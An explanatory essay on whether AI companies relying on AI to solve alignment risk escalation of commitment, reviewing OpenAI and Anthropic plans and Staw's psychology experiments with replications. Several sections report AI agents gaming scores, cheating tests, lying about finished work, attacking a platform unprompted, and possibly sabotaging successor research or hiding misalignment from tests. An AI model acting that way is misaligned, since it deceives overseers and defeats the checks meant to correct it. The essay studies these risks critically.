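# Escalation of commitment in organizations that rely on AI to solve alignment

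## What is the plan to have AI solve alignment, and when does it come due?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, expect AI itself to do a large and growing part of that work. Under such a delegated alignment plan, today's systems help find out how to make more powerful future ones safe. Each company will therefore have to judge repeatedly whether research done largely by machines is good enough to justify building the next system. Psychologists and management scholars have studied for decades how people committed to a plan make that kind of judgement, and have documented many cases of people carrying on too long, a pattern best known as escalation of commitment.

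Alignment is hard because developers train an AI system's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The system produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system towards higher scores. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), identifies generalization as the core difficulty. A system that behaves well in training will meet situations that training never covered, and nobody can be sure what it will do there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Pachocki observes that the same agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, so they had learned one boundary without learning its purpose.

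### How the plan works

The usual reason for giving this research to AI is pace. As AI takes over more of the building of AI, Anthropic argued in August 2026, safety research will keep up only if AI does more of that too. The clearest description of how this might go comes from critics at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They number the systems in order of capability and describe a cycle:

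1. A company has a working system, Agent N, and good reason to think that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1.
3. The researchers combine all the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
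4. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

The hope is that each step up in capability is small enough that the system below can do the research it requires. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, whoever assesses it must also estimate whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Each assessment relies on the ones before it. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

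Humans do less of the work as the cycle repeats. Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and assemble the assessment. Later, the agents invent the research methods and increasingly write the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

### Who has adopted it

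OpenAI set out the plan early, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They acknowledged that nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable systems became. Rather than look for one directly, the company would build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and so "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor". The plan assumes that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance, so people can move from doing the research to reviewing it. It also assumes that a system need only match humans in the relevant fields to be good enough to help, and that such a system will be easier to align than a generally superhuman one.

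The 2022 post lists ways both bets could fail. AI assistance in evaluation could amplify the assistant's subtle biases. The least capable model that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if it is not properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-made research could also make a dangerous successor look safe, even if no system involved is scheming.

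A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, and aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time, by July 2027.

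The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said nobody had settled whether the pledge meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts come from people who left or spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but the accounts agree on the main point.

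OpenAI kept the plan after dissolving the Superalignment team. It reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September 2026 it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects the automated researcher to be able to work as an alignment researcher too. Coding agents were already putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of the human research staff, though people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy. Pachocki includes building the automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" in the first of the company's three priorities. The March 2028 date is eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the problem.

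OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and train their own successors. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of generalization is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. So the company may need the next system to understand whether that system is safe.

Anthropic has stated its version of the plan more tentatively and tested it more publicly. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to its model Claude, while the human role narrows at each step. By its account, people are still better at tasks such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. The August post extends the idea to alignment, suggesting that once Claude is a better alignment researcher than the best humans, "we might want Claude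 to directly align its stronger successors".

Two experiments give an idea of how far along this is. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude worked on getting a weak model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method produced no statistically significant gain on a production-scale model, and some of the agents tried to game the scoring. One dropped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick whichever answer was most common.

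The second experiment comes closer to the plan, which requires a weaker system to do useful alignment work on a stronger one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of correcting an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment tests, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72%. Anthropic says that such tests are only proxies for misalignment in real use and that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training.

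The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes the same strategy and finds it alarming because people will be reading AI-written reports on AI-run experiments, with too little human attention to cover them all. Her account of the facts is close to the companies' own, but she and the companies disagree about whether the checking can be made good enough.

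### When it comes due

A company that adopts the plan keeps building more capable systems before anyone knows how to align them, and expects the research to be done in time. The plan comes due when the company must decide whether to train, use or release the next system, and must justify that decision with the research it deferred.

The plan comes due more than once per model. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. Internal deployment matters most for a delegated alignment plan because that is when a model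 starts work as a researcher on its successor, which may be well before the public sees it.

The company has more than two options. It can delay training, as Anthropic did when it put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It can restrict what a finished model does. For example, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. It can hold a model back from customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), and still use it inside the company. Or it can stop training more capable systems, for a while or for good.

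The milder options can achieve less than they seem to. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra models to more secure research environments, and the computing power allotted to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A halt to training would not have to stop alignment research, because Agent N could keep working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He calls current models an almost endless source of insight and thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, though he adds that pacing does not mean halting.

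### What a "no" would cost

A company that has adopted the plan has arranged much of its business around it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. Refusing to proceed at the decision point would undo that strategy and remove much of the reason researchers work there. A lot of money is also at stake. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and by late November its shares were trading. Amodei says that even a six-week delay is very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

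Anthropic's founding purpose is also at stake. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the company should exist because a careful developer at the frontier can pull the whole industry towards safer practice, leaving the world less at risk than it would be without Anthropic. That argument depends on careful building being enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify the strategy. Mowshowitz may be right about the pressure on Amodei, but that doesn't make the position false, and he grants that there is important truth in it.

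Money, time and reputation already spent are sunk costs. No later choice can recover them, so they give a company no reason to continue. But a company can reasonably consider future benefits, such as revenue, a place at the frontier, the medical advances that Amodei expects from AI, and the defences against other people's AI that Pachocki considers the strongest argument for continuing quickly. Continuing therefore does not by itself show that a company is being driven by its past choices.

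### What would make a company stop

Amodei's November 2026 essay contains the most direct promise to stop. He argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He qualifies the last reason in parentheses, writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

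The promise depends on a belief, and the sentence does not specify what evidence would change that belief. OpenAI's commitments are similar. The company says it will slow or stop when it finds that proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but the post making this commitment sets no test for "unacceptable". Pachocki promises to withhold further scaling "as needed". The Superalignment announcement was more definite in one respect. Under a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved, so OpenAI would not be the only judge. If OpenAI did not reach high confidence, the footnote includes only the hope that the findings would let everyone "plan appropriately".

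Amodei's wording also puts the burden of proof, perhaps unintentionally, on those who think Anthropic should stop. Anthropic would stop if it became convinced that AI cannot be built safely, so ambiguous evidence would leave its plan unchanged. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation puts the burden on the developer, who would have to stop a training run unless it could show that the run was safe enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases of that kind as an aspiration.

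### Three ways of carrying on too long

Research on failing plans uses three terms for errors that look alike from a distance.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a chosen course after signs that it is failing. It happens through repeated decisions over months or years. The classic explanation is that the people who chose the course want to show that they chose well.

Plan continuation bias means carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. It happens over minutes or hours, as when a flight crew continues a landing in worsening weather. It is mainly a problem of attention, because busy people notice each small change without reconsidering the whole plan.

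Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. It can take years, and it can happen without any bad news to explain away, because each uneventful outcome makes the departure look more ordinary until the group no longer sees it as a departure.

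## Why would the evidence at the decision point be ambiguous?

A company can stop a failing plan only if it can tell that the plan is failing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a company that delegates alignment research to AI might not be able to tell, because the research could make a dangerous successor look safe even when no agent is scheming. Evidence at the decision point would be ambiguous even under a weaker version of their argument, in which errors are likely but nobody knows where they are. A fair reader could then take the same results as a reason to continue or as a reason to stop.

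### Measuring alignment through stand-ins

The company wants to know how Agent N+1 will behave when it has real power and nobody is checking. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They test whether a model lies under pressure, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or deliberately build small models that misbehave and practise catching them. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about a more capable system in situations that no test reproduced.

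Bowkis and colleagues call that kind of judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Unlike a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, a fuzzy task has no clear test of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed, because a reviewer's approval is then poor evidence that the answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

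Physics recovered because experiments kept correcting it. Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, that this kind of correction requires tasks where researchers can try something, observe the outcome and adjust without much danger. Work on making AI more capable has many such tasks, since developers can test ability after every change. Alignment research may have few of them where it matters most.

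### Why errors by AI researchers are harder to catch

Human researchers make errors of judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find those of AI agents harder to spot:

1. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve. On tasks that people judge badly, the errors that survive training are the ones people miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that a human would not, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model that it is about to test.
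3. Copies of an agent share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to go wrong together.
4. Agents produce so much research that a safety assessment could draw on more evidence than anyone can trace for hidden connections.
5. A method for aligning systems much smarter than people may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Such errors are fairly easy to catch because the tasks have right answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers of alignment research miss more errors made by AI than by humans, but they do not measure this. They propose an experiment that would help test it, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

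A company that knows all this could avoid being badly misled by trusting AI-written research less. A thousand AI-written papers might then change its opinion only as much as ten good human papers would. But its opinion would also stay close to where it started, and a company that has built its strategy on the plan probably started with a favourable one.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Correct papers can also mislead when their evidence is combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Together the papers look reassuring, but suppose they all assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the characters a model has already learned to imitate. If that framework is wrong, all ten fail at once, and the danger is much greater than it appeared.

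Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks Agent N+1 is equally likely to be scheming or not. Ten papers each report a test that a non-scheming model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so after ten passes the reader should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the framework the papers share is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. A scheming model then passes all ten about 20% of the time, and the reader should put the chance of scheming at 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%. More papers built on the same framework could not bring that chance below one in six.

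Besides shared assumptions, papers can be correlated because human reviewers share biases and research methods spread between projects. Papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The correlations can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

Engineers who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate, sometimes map the dependencies between pieces of evidence in a diagram called a Bayesian belief network. This helps only with dependencies that somebody has noticed. The company could instead ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which makes the evidence easier to combine but relies on the agent's judgement of what matters.

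Since the company may not get a second try, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before anyone relies on them. Training agents on human approval won't achieve this, for the reasons above. Developers could train them on easier, related tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would have to judge the hard task themselves to confirm that it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into pieces that people can check, but some pieces will still call for judgement, and existing methods don't combine correlated pieces well. Making either approach work is an unsolved problem in alignment, so the company would have to solve part of alignment before it could safely hand the rest to AI.

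### Which failures would a company notice?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways the plan could fail. In research sabotage, the company wrongly believes that its current agent is not scheming, and the agent undermines the work on its successor. A capable saboteur would try to make the results look good. In undetected error, the agents are not scheming, but the research or the way people combine it is wrong, and the company is confident in it anyway. In the third, people and agents find no solution, and this is the only case in which the company knows that it has failed.

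So one failure in three gives a signal to stop, and even that signal is less clear than it sounds. For a long time, a research programme that will never succeed looks the same as one that needs more time, so a company could reasonably ask for another six months, repeatedly. A deadline set in advance would help, but only if the work lasts that long. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team well before the team's deadline.

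### What the automated researchers achieved

The strongest evidence for the plan comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the August 2026 study that included Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In the main part of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, publicly available models, including lying under pressure, seeking power, flattering users, leaking private information and hiding uncertainty.

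For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

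(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, where an AI auditor invented scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison.

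For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals averaged 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

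The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change their results, which suggests that they may not need much guidance for this sort of work.

An appendix to the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the check for whether a method had made the model less useful would miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Claude models also did the research, checked it for cheating, and ran and scored the simulated conversations, which is a mild example of the correlation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.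 The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

Someone who wants to continue can fairly argue that agents costing about $4 an hour did useful alignment work, that the work held up on new tests and larger models, and that a weaker model then did much of the same work for a stronger one. It would be just as fair to reply that all of this happened on tasks where people already knew how to measure success. Chen and colleagues chose the tasks for that reason, citing Bowkis and colleagues, and left out the hard-to-supervise work. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". Even the experiment closest to the real plan covered only a small capability gap, with Sonnet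 5 scoring 156 on a broad capability index and the Opus checkpoint scoring 158.

Both readers could have predicted these results, so the results cannot settle their disagreement. A better test would have agents make judgements that are hard to check but whose correct answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research questions that were settled after a model's training data ends, or problems that a specialist can mark but a layperson cannot. Poor results on such a test would count against the plan, unlike poor benchmark scores on deception, which agents could always respond to by trying another method.

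### Where to expect clear results

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, divides the work in a way that helps to locate the ambiguity. Empirical research, which Cotton-Barratt calls science, designs and runs experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work, which Cotton-Barratt calls engineering, makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

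Empirical research should give the clearest results, because its aim and measure are already fixed. Most of Claude's work in August was empirical. People chose the benchmarks and inspected them by hand, which Cotton-Barratt would count as conceptual work. Conceptual work has no verifiable signal of progress, so experts could disagree for years about whether a new theory of what alignment requires is a breakthrough or a dead end.

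Direct work lies in between. Sonnet 5's repair of the Opus checkpoint has a clear score, but it is only as informative as the test behind it. Cotton-Barratt raises the possibility that developers might be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring whether it has. If so, picking the method with the best score could produce a worse-aligned system than following their best judgement would.

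The different types of alignment research will probably not be automated at the same time. Empirical alignment research needs much the same skills as making AI more capable, which companies are already automating, so Cotton-Barratt expects that a lot of automated empirical work may come before good automated versions of the other types. The company would then reach a decision point with many clear experimental results but much less evidence on whether the experiments measured the right things. The April experiment on weak teachers fits this pattern. Anthropic chose that problem because it had a single objective measure, said that most alignment problems are less neat, and suggested that the bottleneck might become evaluating research rather than producing it.

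### Could the evidence turn out to be clear?

Perhaps a system will do something so flagrant that nobody can argue about it. The evidence on misalignment has often been clear so far. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that the misbehaviour seen up to then had been easy to detect. He wrote that models put their bad intentions into their written reasoning and hid them poorly, and that researchers could build fake scenarios that drew the behaviour out. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was hardly subtle either.

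An incident like that is clear evidence about the system that caused it, but the decision is about the next system, after the company has made a repair. If the misbehaviour no longer appears in tests, the repair may have removed the cause, or the new system may have learned to behave during tests. Hubinger reports signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests, and expects later ones to hide misalignment more skilfully.

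Hubinger also uses a scale of difficulty, from a graph by Chris Olah, that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. If aligning AI only means training away visible faults, it is about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects it to succeed. But developers would also succeed in fixing visible faults, at least for a while, if alignment were harder, so their success gives little reason to rule out the harder cases.

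A fault that keeps returning after several repairs would be harder to explain away. Clear evidence could also come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test without getting better at not thinking about the test. Its internal activity therefore need not become harder to read, even if its behaviour becomes harder to judge. If that holds, the evidence could become clearer over time. Ambiguity at the decision point is therefore likely but not certain, though it would be unwise to count on clear evidence.

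Clear evidence of danger is also easier to get than clear evidence of safety. One serious incident can show that a system is unsafe, but a year without one is consistent with both a safe system and a dangerous system that has not yet had a good opportunity to cause harm.

### Small errors over several decisions

Ambiguous evidence does not guarantee a wrong decision, and a careful company might decide correctly most of the time. But even a small chance of error in each decision adds up when the company decides repeatedly, as it does over a chain of assessments.

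Suppose that at each of five decision points there is a 10% chance that the company continues when it should have stopped. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). To keep that chance below 10%, the company would have to hold the chance of error at each decision to about 2%. The chance of error might also grow as systems become harder to assess. If it started at 5% and rose by five percentage points each time, the chance of at least one error would be 56%.

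The errors would probably not be independent, since the same people would be using the same methods, and perhaps the same mistaken framework, each time. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one error, to only 10% if the errors always came together. But if the company did make an error in that case, it would be wrong at all five points, and no later assessment would contradict the earlier ones.

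Some wrong decisions will do little harm, because the company will discover the problem in time to retrain or withdraw the system. Deploying a scheming Agent N+1 as a researcher would be harder to recover from, because the agent would then produce the evidence about Agent N+2.

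## Does being responsible for a plan make people persist after bad results?

The people who judge the evidence at a decision point will often be the people who chose the plan. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the 1976 paper by management scholar Barry Staw that introduced the idea of escalation of commitment, describes an experiment testing whether choosing a plan makes people more likely to continue it after bad results. Other researchers have repeated the experiment, and several have failed to get Staw's result.

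### What Staw did

Staw recruited 240 business students, who took part for course credit. Each played the chief financial officer of a company in decline. The details of the case are available because Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, reused Staw's own materials and printed the figures. Over ten years both of the company's divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, had gone from earning about $15 million a year to losing a little under $1 million. The board had found an extra $10 million for research and development, and all of it had to go to one division. The experiment then ran as follows:

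1. Half of the students chose the division and briefly explained why. The other half read that someone else in the company had already chosen.
2. The story jumped ahead five years. For half of the students in each group, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss. For the rest, the chosen division was the one losing money.
3. Every student had $20 million to divide between the two divisions in any proportion, with future earnings as the goal.

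Staw measured how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million. He had fixed the outcomes in advance, so a student's skill at picking a division did not affect whether it succeeded.

Students who had chosen which division to fund and then saw it fail gave that division 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million. Those whose choice succeeded gave it 46.0%, about $9 million. Students who inherited a failing choice gave it far less than students who had made one, and bad results made less difference to how much they gave.

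Staw took this as evidence of self-justification. In his view, people who caused a loss put in more money because they want a recovery to show that they chose well, a motive that people who inherited the loss don't have.

However, students could not work out the return on a future investment from the figures, and as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a sensible person could defend backing either division. Someone might reasonably think that a struggling division needs the money more. This fits the finding that students responsible for the earlier choice gave their division less than half of the new money if it had recovered. Staw's argument therefore depends mainly on the difference between students who had made the earlier choice and students who had inherited it, because both groups saw the same figures.

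### Money already spent

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied a related effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one of their scenarios, a company has spent $9 million of a planned $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect when a competitor starts selling a better one. About 85% of people said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. Among people told that their company had spent nothing on the plane, more than 80% turned down the same $1 million project.

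Staw varied who had chosen to spend the $10 million, but every student faced the same amount already spent, so his experiment could not have detected a sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer varied the spending and kept the decision-maker the same.

If responsibility drives persistence, an executive who joins an AI company after it has adopted its plan should judge the results more dispassionately. If sunk costs drive it, the newcomer will also be inclined to continue, and the board may be too. Christopher Olivola (2018) found that people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into making it. OpenAI's history also suggests that personal responsibility explains at most part of the persistence there, since the company kept its plan after Leike and Sutskever left.

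People sometimes exploit sunk costs on purpose. In 1981 the journalist Mark Dowie quoted a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have new plants well under way before opponents could challenge them, because by then "no one in their right mind will stop us". The executive's reasoning is partly sound, because a half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build. Finishing it can therefore be sensible even for someone who ignores the money already spent. Arkes and Blumer controlled for this by making the remaining cost $1 million in both versions.

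The sunk cost effect is fairly reliable when researchers ask people what they would do in an imagined case, but less reliable when people act. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) tested the same participants both ways and found the usual effect in the imagined cases. In a task that measured actual behaviour, they found the reverse, with people who had spent more being quicker to give up.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

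Ming Singer and Alan Singer reported an early failure to replicate Staw's result in the mid-1980s. They put 96 people in the condition that had produced Staw's largest figure, in which they were responsible for a decision that then had bad results. These subjects reinvested 46% on average, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

Armstrong and colleagues expected Staw's result to hold in marketing. They changed the spending from research to advertising, and later to product design, but otherwise stayed close to his experiment. The second decision came five years after the first in some versions and five quarters after in others. All 365 students made the first choice themselves. The table gives the share of the new money that went to the original choice.

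| Decision | Students | Interval | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | 119 | 5 years | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising | 79 | 5 years | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising | 26 | 5 years | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising | 28 | 5 quarters | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising | 56 | 5 years | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising | 49 | 5 quarters | 58.1% | 54.2% |
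| Product design | 59 | 5 years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design | 68 | 5 quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

In five of the seven new comparisons, students gave more to a division that was doing well. In the other two they gave more to one that was doing badly, as Staw found, but chance could easily have produced differences of that size. On average across all seven, students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones.

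The experiments used small groups, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their results count against the idea that people invest more money after bad news than after good news. But no participants took over a first choice that someone else had made, so the experiments leave open whether people responsible for a plan persist more than others.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's case into Polish and ran it online with all four groups. They had 365 participants after excluding 60 who had finished suspiciously fast or taken more than 50 minutes. Participants gave somewhat more money to divisions that were doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83) or on how they responded to bad results (p = 0.70). Neither skill with numbers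 nor a tendency to stop and reflect predicted how much a person gave to the original choice.

Białek and colleagues call their participants' preference for successful divisions consistent with Staw's finding, but Staw's students who were responsible for the first investment gave more to failing divisions. Students in 1976 may have seen the second investment as a rescue, whereas Polish internet users in 2021 apparently saw it as a bet on the stronger division.

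The replication left out a step of Staw's procedure that could matter. Staw asked responsible students to write down why they had made their choice. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because writing a reason also makes people remember the information better, which is a fair concern. But if self-justification explains Staw's result, putting a reason in writing may be part of what makes people feel bound by a choice. Executives also put their reasons in writing, in essays, strategy documents and letters to investors.

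The sample was also less able to test Staw's theory than its size suggests. It gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. But the main comparison in Staw's theory is between two quarters of it, the people who chose a failing division and those who inherited one. With about 90 people in each group, the difference would have to be roughly 0.4 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

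Other attempts have had partial success. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) redesigned the experiment to meet the standards of experimental economics. People reacted differently to a bad signal when it was linked to a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the first investment. Men and women also differed. This supports the view that responsibility matters, but people who react differently to bad news don't necessarily invest more after it.

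Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested whether handing a decision to someone new reduces escalation. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, the researchers preregistered their replication, committing to their method and analysis before collecting data. They report "partial support" for Staw's findings on responsibility.

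Białek and colleagues mention two earlier studies that further complicate the evidence. Schoorman, Mayer and colleagues (1994) found escalation in simulated managerial decisions. Pedell, Rötzel and Seethamraju (2017) found it among German but not Chinese participants.

### What the pooled evidence adds

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012), the most cited meta-analysis on this subject, statistically combined the results of many studies. It found that people persisted more when they were personally responsible for the initial decision. They also persisted more when they had already put in more money or time, when the project was nearer completion, when failure threatened their view of themselves, and when the decision was uncertain. They persisted less when they learned about other ways to use the money.

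Experience, expertise and confidence in one's own ability were all associated with more persistence, so seasoned executives may not do better than students. Group cohesion was the strongest social cause, which seems relevant to companies whose staff joined because they believed in the mission.

The pooled average will be too high if journals were more willing to publish experiments that found escalation than experiments that did not, and the failed replications since 2012 give some reason to suspect this. Sleesman and colleagues also criticized researchers for concentrating on projects and individual psychology and neglecting social and structural causes, so the evidence is thinnest on organizational causes.

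A later meta-analysis of 98 measurements of the sunk cost effect confirmed that the effect exists but found that its size depends on the kind of decision. The decision can be whether to put more into an unfinished project or whether to use something already paid for, such as a ticket. A delegated alignment plan resembles only the unfinished project. Older adults were less prone to the effect than younger ones, so studies that rely mostly on students may overstate it.

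Sleesman and colleagues reviewed the subject again in 2018, covering entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Everest. Delaware Public Media asked Sleesman about a rail project whose projected cost had more than tripled since voters approved it. Sleesman said the project had "taken on a life of its own", pointing to the families and businesses that had already moved and the thousands of construction workers who had started work. Those pressures would exist even if no leader needed to feel vindicated.

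### Rival explanations

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) describes a test on 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. The result only loosely fits the self-justification explanation. Self-justification should raise persistence when a person both made the choice and got a bad result, and do little otherwise.

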